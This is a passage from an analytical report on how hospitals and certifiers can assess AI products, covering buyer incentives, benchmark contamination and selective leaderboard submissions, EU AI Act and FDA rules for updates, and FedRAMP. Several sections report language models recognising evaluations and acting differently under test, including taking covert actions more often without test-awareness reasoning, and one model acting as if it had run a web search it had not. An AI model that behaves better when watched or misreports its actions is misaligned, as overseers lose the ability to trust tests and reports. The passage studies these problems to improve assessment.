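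Nobody yet knows how assessors inside AI companies will behave when a bad verdict would delay a valuable product. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the independence of AI evaluation and the state of its science. Independence alone would not make up for poor tests. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

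### Buyers' own motives

A hospital that assesses an alert itself avoids the certifier's conflict of interest. It wants an alert that works, because its patients and nurses suffer if the alert fails. But the people who fill in the rubric may have different interests from the hospital as a whole.

Suppose a local test costs a hospital $30,000 and has a 20% chance of revealing a fault that would cost it $400,000. The test would save $80,000 on average, more than it costs, so the hospital should run it. But the project manager has to pay for it from the project budget, and a bad result would delay a launch promised to the board. Most of the savings would go to other departments, so the manager can have good reason to skip a test that the hospital needs.

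Some organizations also buy AI because they want to be seen using it, as with the document-tagging tool that Kim and colleagues examined. Once senior managers have announced such a project, the staff who score it know that a favorable result is welcome. Without falsifying anything, they can give 75% instead of 50% for an ambiguous test report, or accept the provider's explanation for a missing figure. A consultant who will earn more from installing the system than from assessing it has the same incentive to score generously.

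Other buyers mainly want a file that will protect them from blame. A certificate from a well-known body helps even if it covers only the provider's processes, because staff can say they relied on experts. A local test is riskier because if it finds that the alert catches 69% of deteriorating patients when the rubric requires 70%, the hospital has a document proving it knew about the weakness. These buyers may prefer not to have that document, although it would help the nurses decide how far to trust the alert.

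Buyers can adapt several parts of the Gujarat system. A hospital can give the scoring to people who did not propose the purchase and will not run the project. It can pay consultants the same flat fee whether or not the purchase goes ahead. It can have someone else rescore a random fifth of its purchases from the original evidence. A hospital too small to separate these roles could exchange files with a neighbouring hospital, and each could score the other's products without knowing which product the managers prefer.

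## How tests and questionnaires are gamed

An assessor with no financial interest in the outcome can still pass a weak product if the provider knows how the assessment works. A provider can train its system on the test, submit a different version from the one it sells, or write polished answers to a questionnaire it has seen before. The system may also behave differently during a test. Some of this happens without intent to deceive, but the buyer still gets a misleading result.

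The risk of gaming depends partly on who runs the test. A central test, such as a certifier's examination or a public benchmark, produces one result that many buyers use, whereas a buyer's own test covers one organisation's work and few outsiders see the test.

### Training on the test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a fix. Automatic tests that the model cannot see then check whether the fix works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems to remove faulty ones. AI companies widely used it to report progress. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it.

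The problems and their solutions are public, so developers can accidentally collect them in their training data. Researchers call this contamination. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the exact wording or the original human fix for some problems. In one case, Google's model did this when given only the problem's identification code.

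Many of the automatic checks were also faulty. Engineers audited 138 problems that an older OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. One check, for example, required a function name that wasn't in the problem description. The flawed problems make up 16% of the set, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score above about 84%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, while the best score had risen by only six points in the previous six months. Contamination could therefore account for as many points as half a year's apparent progress, although OpenAI did not measure how much of any score it explains.

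A provider can also benefit from training on similar questions without seeing the test itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data but the same training budget. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test that closely tracks the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

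Central tests are more exposed to this kind of gaming because a good score on a well-known test helps a provider sell to many buyers. Few providers would train a model on one hospital's records just to win its contract. But a provider may already have those records for another reason, such as the local training that Epic recommends for its sepsis model. In that case, the hospital should test the model on patients admitted after the training data ended.

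### Submitting a different version

Chatbot Arena allowed some providers to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

Picking the best score inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points. The average gain from submitting *N* equally good versions is then

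gain = *m*(*N*) × standard error

where *m*(*N*) is the average highest value among *N* random draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Versions tested | *m*(*N*) | Average gain from luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points |

Real versions differ in quality, so a provider can gain more than this. Two versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the advantage of choosing the best of several scores follows from arithmetic. The researchers recommend that the leaderboard publish every score and limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time.

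The same arithmetic applies to the hypothetical deterioration alert, which catches 80% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of seven points between hospitals. A provider that tried it at ten hospitals and reported only the best result could typically claim about 91% (80 + 1.54 × 7).

A provider can also submit a version that buyers cannot get. Meta's entry on the leaderboard was a "customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement from the leaderboard's operator in The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. The version Meta had released ranked 32nd when the operator tested it, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did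 not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "experimental". But Meta did not make clear that the score belonged to a different model from the one people could download.

Mismatches between the tested system and the product can also arise without gaming. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's protective policies caused an older model to answer about 8% of the tasks. The firm included those answers in its scores. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A buyer needs to know which set-up matches the product it would use.

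Central tests are again easier to game than a buyer's own tests, because the provider often supplies the copy of the system to be tested. A hospital can test the copy its nurses will use, but it loses this advantage if it relies on a demonstration the provider has set up specially.

### Behaving differently under test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. US regulators made the deception public in September 2015, after researchers at West Virginia University measured exhaust gases during ordinary driving. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the software, because the cars would have passed again.

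A similar concern arose earlier with household appliances. *Energy Star Program* (2010), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, mentioned findings that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate energy tests.

A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen had to write software to do so. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest. The paper treats these figures as an upper limit, because a model may not consider the question unless asked.

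*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) found that GPT-5.2 classified between 98.9% and 100% of runs on each group of OpenAI's standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Two of the tests were private, so the model did not need to have seen the questions before to recognize a test. It appeared to rely largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

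It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two studies. In one, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being in a test changed how often it took covert actions. The other found at most small effects on models' answers. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that the model in the first study acted covertly less often with this reasoning and more often without it. A model could therefore look safer in a test than it is in use.

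AI companies have reported the problem in their own models. Anthropic said it did not publish full results from a set of extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often stated that it was in a test, so the company did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that such statements were significantly more common than in earlier models but had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Counting these statements can miss part of the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of all six models it examined differed between tests and real use, though this does not prove that the models acted on the difference.

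For a hospital, the risk mainly concerns products such as chatbots and note-writing software. An alert that calculates a score from vital signs will normally give the same score for the same record, unless the provider has added software that detects tests, as Volkswagen did. Central tests are again more exposed because they tend to have a standard format. A hospital's test can resemble ordinary work much more closely, unless staff write it as a list of exam questions.

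### Polished answers to a known questionnaire

Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. For its 2010 report, GAO set up four fake companies and applied for the label for 20 fictitious products. The programme approved 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, probably because the efficiency figures were plausible and nobody read the description. Officials questioned the claim that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any similar product on their list, but accepted an email from the fake company confirming the figure.

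Only four of the products needed outside verification. Officials rejected a fan after the laboratory named in the application told them it had not tested the fan, and a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. The application for an air cleaner left out the laboratory's file number. The fake company assured officials by email that the air cleaner met the safety standard, and they approved it without contacting the laboratory. Officials never responded to the application for the fourth product, a string of lights.

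The investigation shows that officials could not tell a real product from an invented one by reading the form. It does not show how many real manufacturers lied, and GAO did not examine the checks on products already on sale. Officials were already planning to have outside laboratories test most kinds of product before approval. Wendt reported in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* that the programme was changing its certification process after the "embarrassing" findings. Since 2011, manufacturers have needed an outside certifier's approval to use the label.

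A buyer's questionnaire is usually more vulnerable to polished answers than a certifier's assessment. A provider that answers the same public questions for many customers can learn which wording satisfies them, while each customer sees only the final answers. A certifier can ask for the records behind an answer, but Energy Star shows that a central programme loses this advantage if it only reads forms. A hospital can contact the laboratory or certifier that a provider names, which is the check that stopped the fan.

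### When buyers share the same mistake

Suppose 100 hospitals are considering an alert with a serious fault, and a central test wrongly passes bad systems 5% of the time (these numbers are invented). If every hospital relies on the test, there is a 95% chance that none buys the alert and a 5% chance that all 100 do, so on average five hospitals are exposed.

If each hospital instead runs its own, cruder test, which wrongly passes bad systems 30% of the time, about 30 will buy the alert. The central test is much better by this measure, but with separate tests at least one hospital will almost certainly catch the fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that *n* hospitals all miss it is 0.3ⁿ. That is 2.7% for three hospitals, which is lower than for the central test, and about six in a million for ten. The 70 or so hospitals that find the fault can then warn the other 30.

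The hospitals need to share their passes as well as their failures. If the separate tests also wrongly fail good systems 10% of the time, about ten of the 100 hospitals would reject a good alert. One failure is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but 70 out of 100 would be strong evidence.

This protection disappears if the hospitals all score the same answer sheet from the provider. Suppose there is a 30% chance that every hospital misses the fault when reading the sheet, and that otherwise they all find it. Each hospital is wrong as often as before, and the average number exposed is still 30. But there is now a 30% chance that all 100 hospitals buy the alert without finding the fault.

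| What the hospitals rely on | Average number exposed before any warning | Chance that nobody finds the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One central test | 5 | 5% |
| 100 independent tests | 30 | Almost zero |
| 100 readings of one answer sheet | 30 | 30% |

Sharing the scores doesn't help, because they all come from the same evidence. Local tests help only if the hospitals run them regardless of what is on the sheet. If there is a 10% chance that a convincing sheet leads every hospital to skip its test, the chance that nobody finds the fault is at least 10%, however many hospitals take part. Hospitals that all use the same benchmark or the same consultant's report have a similar problem.

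### Which defences work

Each of the main defences is strong against some kinds of gaming and weak against others.

| Problem | Secret, changing questions | Random re-tests of the version on sale | Private local data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the test | Strong | Weak if the questions stay the same | Strong if the provider has not had the data |
| A different version | Weak | Strong | Strong if the hospital tests the installed copy |
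| Different behaviour under test | Weak | Strong only in normal conditions | Fairly strong |
| Polished answers | Some help | Strong for claims a test can measure | Strong for claims a test can measure |

**Secret questions** are hard to train on, and OpenAI recommends that more benchmarks use privately written tasks. They do not hide that a test is taking place, as GPT-5.2's results on private tests showed. They also lose their secrecy with use. Developers that run their own models for Chatbot Arena receive every question users send to those models, according to Singh and colleagues. A certifier that sends its questions to a provider's servers likewise has to trust the provider not to keep them. The certifier can run the model on its own computers or replace the questions after each round. New questions cost money and may differ in difficulty from the old ones, so it would also need to check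 that scores from different rounds are comparable.

**Random re-tests** work best if the assessor obtains the product as an ordinary customer would, without warning the provider. They resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, but the assessor checks the product on sale instead of another assessor's measurements. If the assessor re-tests a random 20% of products each year, a provider that sells an inferior version still has a 51% chance of escaping a re-test for three years (0.8³), so the penalty must be large enough to deter cheating despite those odds. A lower score does not prove deception, because the provider may have released an ordinary update. A re-test under the original laboratory conditions can also miss the problem, as the Volkswagen case showed.

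A test built from **private local data** can look like normal use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of these replays as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

The replays also helped to predict how new models would behave after release. For types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But their estimates of frequency could be far off. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and this misbehaviour was 21 times as common after release as the replays had predicted. The researchers attribute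 this mainly to differences between the test set-up and the real product. They work for OpenAI and studied only its models, so the results may not carry over to other companies' products.

A hospital can do something similar by running note-writing software on recordings of past consultations, or the alert on stored patient records. It should use the same settings and connections as in normal use, because even OpenAI's predictions got worse when these differed. The hospital will often have too few cases to measure accuracy precisely, but the provider cannot prepare for records it has never seen. Letting the provider choose the records removes much of this protection.

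## What happens when the model changes after assessment

A test or certificate covers one version of the deterioration alert, with one set of connections and settings. If the provider later retrains the model or the hospital changes the alert threshold, the result may no longer hold, and the certificate will not show the change.

The general-purpose models inside many products change especially quickly. The two best models in Epoch AI's October 2026 test of its own work both had successors when Epoch published new results in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored much higher than Fable 5.1, while GPT-6.2 Astra only matched its predecessor. A buyer could not have predicted from the version numbers which update would matter more.

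### What can change

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, distinguishes four layers at which a system can change. The examples in the table apply them to the hospital.

| Layer | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider retrains the alert on newer records |
| Rest of the system | IT staff connect the alert to a new laboratory feed |
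| Safeguards | The provider loosens a filter on what a chatbot may recommend |
| Organisation | Fewer nurses are on duty to answer alerts at night |

Only the first would normally give the model a new version number.

An update can also pass an accuracy test and still disrupt a ward. If it added 13 points to every patient's score, the AUROC would not change, because the model would still rank patients in the same order. But a hospital that left its threshold at 54 would get the alerts that a threshold of 41 would have produced before the update. On the campuses Edelson and colleagues studied, that would have raised the share of flagged admissions from 10.5% to 33.5%.

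CERRE describes a hospital where a change to one AI system impairs another. The first system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second, from a different provider, monitors patients for deterioration afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alert threshold, with looser limits for low-risk patients. The first provider then recalibrates its model on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. If this moved 100 of every 1,000 patients from high to low risk (an invented figure), the second system would apply looser limits to those 100, although nobody had changed it or tested it with the new estimates.

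Two members of a hospital's staff could get answers from different versions of a model on the same day, because providers often send randomly selected users to an updated version to compare it with the current one. According to CERRE, it is unclear whether EU law treats such a trial as development work or as the release of a modified system.

### When EU law requires a new assessment

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The definition on the European Commission's page leads to two questions about any change made after a high-risk system goes on sale:

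1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in its initial assessment? If so, the modification is not substantial.
2. If not, does the change affect compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system? If it does either, the system needs a new assessment.

The requirement for a new assessment applies even if the modified system stays with its current buyer and the provider sells no more copies. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

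The European Commission's *Recital 128* page lists a new operating system or software architecture among the changes that can require a new assessment. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, which seems broader than the definition. A cautious provider would therefore reassess a system before knowing whether a change had harmed it. The second assessment can take less work because, as CERRE points out, the Commission's general guide to product rules does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

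Many ordinary updates are hard to classify. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, with new data and video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. The classification is less clear if the retailer only lowers the shortlist cut-off in the provider's own settings, or if the provider replaces the underlying general-purpose model and accuracy changes significantly. The Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines when CERRE wrote in June 2026.

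A provider can avoid some reassessments by planning for a wide range of changes at the start. The plan is useful if it states what will change and how far performance may move. One that mentions only "periodic improvements" would give a buyer little protection. A notified body could object to a plan that vague for the hospital's patient-recognition cameras. The provider of the hospital's applicant-ranking software uses internal control, so it both writes the plan and decides whether the plan is good enough.

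Many small updates can also add up to a large change, so CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. It otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, so that fear of a new assessment doesn't discourage providers from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input, and such companies would benefit from a narrow rule. The concern is still reasonable, because a provider that postpones a correction to avoid paperwork leaves the fault in place.

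The transition rules could have the same effect. An alert that goes on sale before August 2028 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, so its provider could have a reason to patch a weak model instead of redesigning it.

Certificates also expire. The European Commission's *Article 44* page gives a maximum of five years for AI in regulated products, such as the alert, and four for listed uses, such as the cameras. A provider that releases a version every four months would release 15 in five years. A notified body can renew a certificate after reassessing the system. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. No notified body certifies the ranking software, so it has no certificate expiry date.

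### When a buyer becomes the provider

Buyers change systems too, and some changes make them legally responsible for the result. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a buyer takes on a provider's obligations if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk
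- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital can easily fall into the third case with a general-purpose chatbot. If its personnel department builds a tool on one to rank job applicants, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must carry out internal control itself. If staff only ask the chatbot to summarise CVs and then rank the applicants themselves, CERRE considers the hospital's legal position less clear.

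The original company is then no longer the provider of that system, but it still has to help. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. Companies that breach these duties can be fined. However, a company owes none of this help if it clearly stated that buyers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital should look for such a statement before building anything, because otherwise it could have to prove that a model it cannot examine complies.

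Moving the threshold on the deterioration alert is less drastic, and the provider can plan for it. The hospital can ask which range of settings the original assessment covered, then stay within that range or find out what a wider range would require.

### Change plans in the United States

The FDA lets a provider agree on future changes when it first applies to sell a device. The provider submits a predetermined change control plan, which reviewers assess along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain three parts:

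- **The planned changes**, such as retraining the model on new records.
- **The method** for developing, testing and releasing them.
- **An impact assessment** of what the changes could improve or harm.

The provider can then release the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. This applies to all three routes to market, including the 510(k).

Suppose the provider of the deterioration alert plans to retrain its model once a year, using the same kinds of data. It commits to releasing a new version only if the AUROC is at least 0.80 overall and no more than 0.02 below the originally cleared version in any age group. The impact assessment lists extra false alarms as a risk, so the method also limits the share of patients the alert may flag. The table applies these limits to three updates with invented results.

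| Update | Result | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| First retraining | 0.82 overall, every limit met | Release it under the plan |
| Second retraining | 0.83 overall, but down from 0.78 to 0.74 for patients over 80 | Improve it before release |
| Extension to children's wards | Not in the plan | Ask the FDA to review it |

Comparing every version with the one the FDA cleared prevents the gradual decline that can occur when each version only has to match the previous one. But the FDA has assessed only the plan, not the retrained model. The provider runs the tests and decides whether the new version passes, so each update is a self-assessment by the provider under rules a regulator has approved. The hospital should ask for the test results, though they may not apply to its own patients.

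The FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024 with a new section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists. The agency issued another final version in August 2025. That version also covers labelling and when a change still needs a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

Few providers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Of the 1,016 AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024, 15 (1.5%) had one. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that most manufacturers still did not use them, which the study's researchers called a "missed opportunity". Many older devices reached the market before the guidance existed, and providers can only plan for changes they can predict. Some may also expect to change their products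 very little, which would make the low figure less worrying.

### How often the current version has a certificate

If an assessment takes *T* months and the provider releases a new version every *R* months, the current version has a valid assessment for at most

coverage = 1 − T / R

of the time, or never if *T* is as long as *R* or longer. With a three-month assessment and a new version every four months, each version spends three months waiting and one month certified, so coverage is 25%. If versions arrive every two months, the certifier finishes its work on each one after its successor has replaced it.

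| Assessment takes | New version every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 month | 92% | 83% | 75% | 50% |
| 1 week | 98% | 96% | 94% | 88% |

These are upper limits, reached only if the certifier assesses every version and starts on the day of its release. If it assesses only every second version, coverage halves.

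The formula applies when a provider can release a version before anyone has assessed it, as with voluntary certificates and hospitals' own tests. If the law requires approval first, every version on sale has been assessed, but buyers have to wait for each new one. With a three-month assessment and a new version every four months, they would use software that was between three and seven months old. This delay may be acceptable for an alert that already works well, but harder to justify if the new version corrects a dangerous fault.

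### When one certificate is cheaper than many tests

One certification can save many buyers from doing the same work. If it costs *C*, and each of *N* buyers would otherwise spend *c* on its own assessment, certification is cheaper overall when

N > C / c

With an invented cost of $100,000 for certification and $5,000 for each buyer's assessment, it pays off above 20 buyers. But a certifier cannot do all of a hospital's work, such as checking its data feeds. If a share *s* of the work has to be local, certification saves each buyer only (1 − *s*)*c*, and the threshold rises to

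N > C / [(1 − s)c]

If half the assessment work is local, certification needs more than 40 buyers to be worthwhile. A widely sold alert could easily have that many, since hundreds of US hospitals used Epic's sepsis model, but a tool for a rare disease might not.

Frequent updates raise the threshold further. If buyers arrive at random times and only 25% find a certificate for the current version, the other 75% have to do the full assessment themselves. The provider would then need more than 160 buyers per version (40 / 0.25) for certification to be worthwhile. Faster assessment or fewer releases would lower this number.

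The calculation considers only cost and treats the two kinds of assessment as equally good. A certifier with access to the provider's data may find faults that no buyer could, which would justify certification even for a product with few buyers.

### Keeping the result current

**Version pinning** means the buyer stays on the version it assessed until it has checked the next one. This solves the coverage problem if the provider keeps the old version available long enough. A hospital that needs six weeks to test a new version should ask for at least six weeks of overlap and notice of the change. Pinning is a poor choice if the old version has a security flaw, and it doesn't stop other parts of the system from changing. In CERRE's hospital example, pinning the deterioration software would not have helped, because the change was in the risk estimates the software received.

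**Triggered re-tests** follow a new version or another specified change, such as a new laboratory system. They can need far fewer patients than the first assessment because the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same records. Suppose the old version caught 84 of 105 patients who deteriorated. The new version misses 12 of those 84 but catches two patients the old one missed, for a total of 74. If the versions were equally good, a split as uneven as 12 to two would occur only about 1.3% of the time. If the hospital had tested them on separate groups of 105 patients, a gap this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

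A hospital with 1,500 stays a year might have these 105 cases, but not enough cases to measure either version's accuracy precisely. It needs to save the records in a form both versions can read, and have access to both versions at the same time. Re-tests also depend on someone noticing that a trigger has occurred, so they work best when the provider has to announce every version.

Continuous monitoring can reveal unannounced changes, some much sooner than others. Suppose a hospital has 300 stays a month and the alert normally flags 18% of patients, or 54. With only chance variation, the monthly count would almost always fall between 34 and 74. If an update raised the share to 28%, the count would rise to about 84, and the hospital would probably notice within a month.

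A fall in the alert's sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it catches, is much harder to detect. If 7% of patients deteriorate, the hospital has 21 cases a month, and an alert with 80% sensitivity catches about 17 of them. At 65% sensitivity, it would catch about 14, and the difference could easily be chance. The hospital would typically need about three months of data to notice the fall by the same standard. Monitoring can also make a good alert look bad, because a patient who recovers after a nurse's early visit may count as a false alarm.

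The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale as well. The July 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. A hospital that wants specific figures from the provider, such as alert rates at similar hospitals, should therefore request them in the contract.

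For the deterioration alert, the hospital would be sensible to pin the version, re-test it before each update and track the number of alerts every week. Pinning a chatbot is often harder because the provider runs it on its own servers and may withdraw old versions. The hospital can regularly test the chatbot on a fixed set of realistic tasks, even when the provider has not announced a change.

### AI-assisted assessment

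AI tools could shorten assessments by reading technical documents, comparing two versions of a file or writing test cases. OpenAI used one model to question three others when it looked for leaked SWE-bench answers. Notified bodies also use AI. RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments* reports on a panel in Barcelona where experts discussed the uses and pitfalls of AI for notified bodies and manufacturers.

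How much time an AI tool saves depends on which part of the assessment is slow. If a three-month assessment consists of two months of reading and one month of testing, and the tool cuts the reading to two weeks, the assessment takes a month and a half. With a new version every four months, the current version would have a completed assessment about 63% of the time, up from 25%. The tool would help much less if the assessor spent most of the three months waiting for new patient records.

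AI could also make buyers' own tests cheaper. Suppose it cut each hospital's testing costs from $5,000 to $1,000, while certification still cost $100,000 and hospitals still had to do half the testing themselves. Certification would then save money overall only if more than 200 hospitals relied on it, up from 40. Small hospitals without an analyst might benefit most from cheaper tests, provided someone there could recognise a wrong answer.

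An AI assessor can make mistakes that are hard to spot, as GPT-6 Astra did with its flawed experiment in Epoch's October test. A tool that made a similar error in a conformity assessment could reject a good alert or approve a bad one, and give a convincing explanation either way. Providers might also learn to write documents that the tool rates highly, much as they can learn which questionnaire answers satisfy buyers. If many certifiers used the same tool, they could all miss the same fault.

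A certifier can measure part of this risk by planting known faults in old files and running the tool on them. If the tool finds all of 60 varied faults, it probably misses less than about 5% of faults of that kind. The certifier would have to repeat the test whenever the tool's own model changed, because this result, too, applies to only one version. Until certifiers publish such figures, a buyer has more reason to trust AI for work that a person can check quickly, such as finding the paragraph that changed between two versions, than for deciding whether a system passes.

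## Ways of dividing the work between certifier and buyer

A certifier and a hospital can check different things. If a flaw in the deterioration alert lets an intruder read patient records, every hospital with that version has the flaw, so one competent test can serve them all. Whether the night staff can answer the alerts depends on the ward, so an outside test can't determine it.

### Common and site-specific properties

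Who should check a property depends on whether it varies between hospitals and who has the evidence. The table applies this to the alert.

| Property | Varies between hospitals? | Who can best check it | What the other side adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of the software | Little | Certifier | The hospital controls its own accounts and network |
| Documentation | No | Certifier | The hospital checks that the intended purpose fits its wards |
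| Baseline accuracy on a fixed set of records | No | Certifier | The hospital compares those patients with its own |
| Accuracy for small groups, such as patients over 80 | Often | Several hospitals together | The certifier supplies a test method |
| Accuracy on the hospital's own patients | Yes | Hospital | Outside studies make up for a small sample |
| Data feeds and units | Yes | Hospital IT staff | The provider states what the software expects |
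| Number of alerts and staff to answer them | Yes | Ward managers | The provider gives results for several thresholds |
| How nurses use the alerts | Yes | Hospital | The provider reports misuse seen elsewhere |

Both sides can skip a check if each assumes the other has done it. Suppose a certifier tests the alert at a threshold of 50 and the hospital runs it at 60. The certificate is accurate and the hospital has enough nurses, but nobody has measured how many deteriorating patients the alert misses at 60. To prevent this, the certifier can state which settings it tested and list the checks it left to the buyer.

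Several existing and proposed arrangements combine outside and local work. In the table, FedRAMP covers cloud services that US government agencies buy, the next three arrangements concern hospitals, and the last concerns employers.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who pays | What buyers can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Outside security assessor | Provider | Security evidence |
| Health AI assurance laboratories | Laboratory with patient records | Provider or buyers | Accuracy results |
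| Joint Commission guidance | Hospital | Hospital | Methods |
| Pooled testing | Group of buyers | The group | Methods and results |
| New York City's hiring-tool law | Independent auditor | Employer or software vendor | Audits of the same tool |

### FedRAMP

Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which dates from 2011, an outside assessor tests the security of a cloud service, and agencies reuse the evidence instead of each repeating the test. Each agency still manages its own accounts and settings and decides whether the service suits its data.

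Under the original route, providers often spent years preparing documents, finding an agency to sponsor them and waiting for review, according to FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026). The need for a sponsor made it hard for new companies to enter, because they had to persuade an agency to sponsor them before they had the authorisation that agencies look for. The sponsor also had to do much of the work of the first review, which later agencies benefited from.

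In spring 2025 the programme launched a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. It removes the sponsor, has FedRAMP's own office review new applications, and automates much of the assessment. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP news 2026* (2026), a page from a company that sells services in this market, reports that providers must continuously validate a set of security indicators instead of describing their controls in writing. Low-risk services have 56 indicators and moderate-risk services have 61.

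FedRAMP authorisations have become faster and more frequent. The GSA, which runs the programme, estimates that each one takes about five weeks, compared with an average of over a year in 2024 (Nextgov, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025). By July 2025 FedRAMP had completed 114 authorisations for the fiscal year, more than double the previous year's total (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP reports that it finished the year with 144 and no backlog.

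The redesign cannot explain most of that increase. Its pilot had produced only 12 authorisations from 26 submissions by September 2025, so the great majority of the 144 came through the older route. The pilot authorisations were for low-risk services, and a system that handles patient records would need stricter checks. None of the figures measure security. To find out whether the services are more secure, someone would have to compare security failures or retest a sample of services from each route.

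Some of the backlog may remain. Mondaq's *FedRAMP issues final proposed changes to cloud authorization process* (2026) describes a later proposal to reduce "some of the authorization backlog" by letting providers on the older route apply without a sponsor for a limited time. They would still need a full outside assessment and have to submit everything by 16 December 2026. Perhaps FedRAMP had cleared the applications waiting for its own review, while other providers were still looking for a sponsor.

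According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, no participant in the pilot was interested in reusing an existing assessment such as SOC 2, a widely used type of security report. A provider may find it easier to produce new evidence than to match an old report to different requirements. The submissions ranged from very good to "terribly confusing", which suggests that automation doesn't remove the need for a clear format.

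A hospital could use a FedRAMP authorisation to answer most of the security questions in its rubric. The authorisation would not help with accuracy, because FedRAMP does not test whether an alert flags the right patients.

### Health AI assurance laboratories

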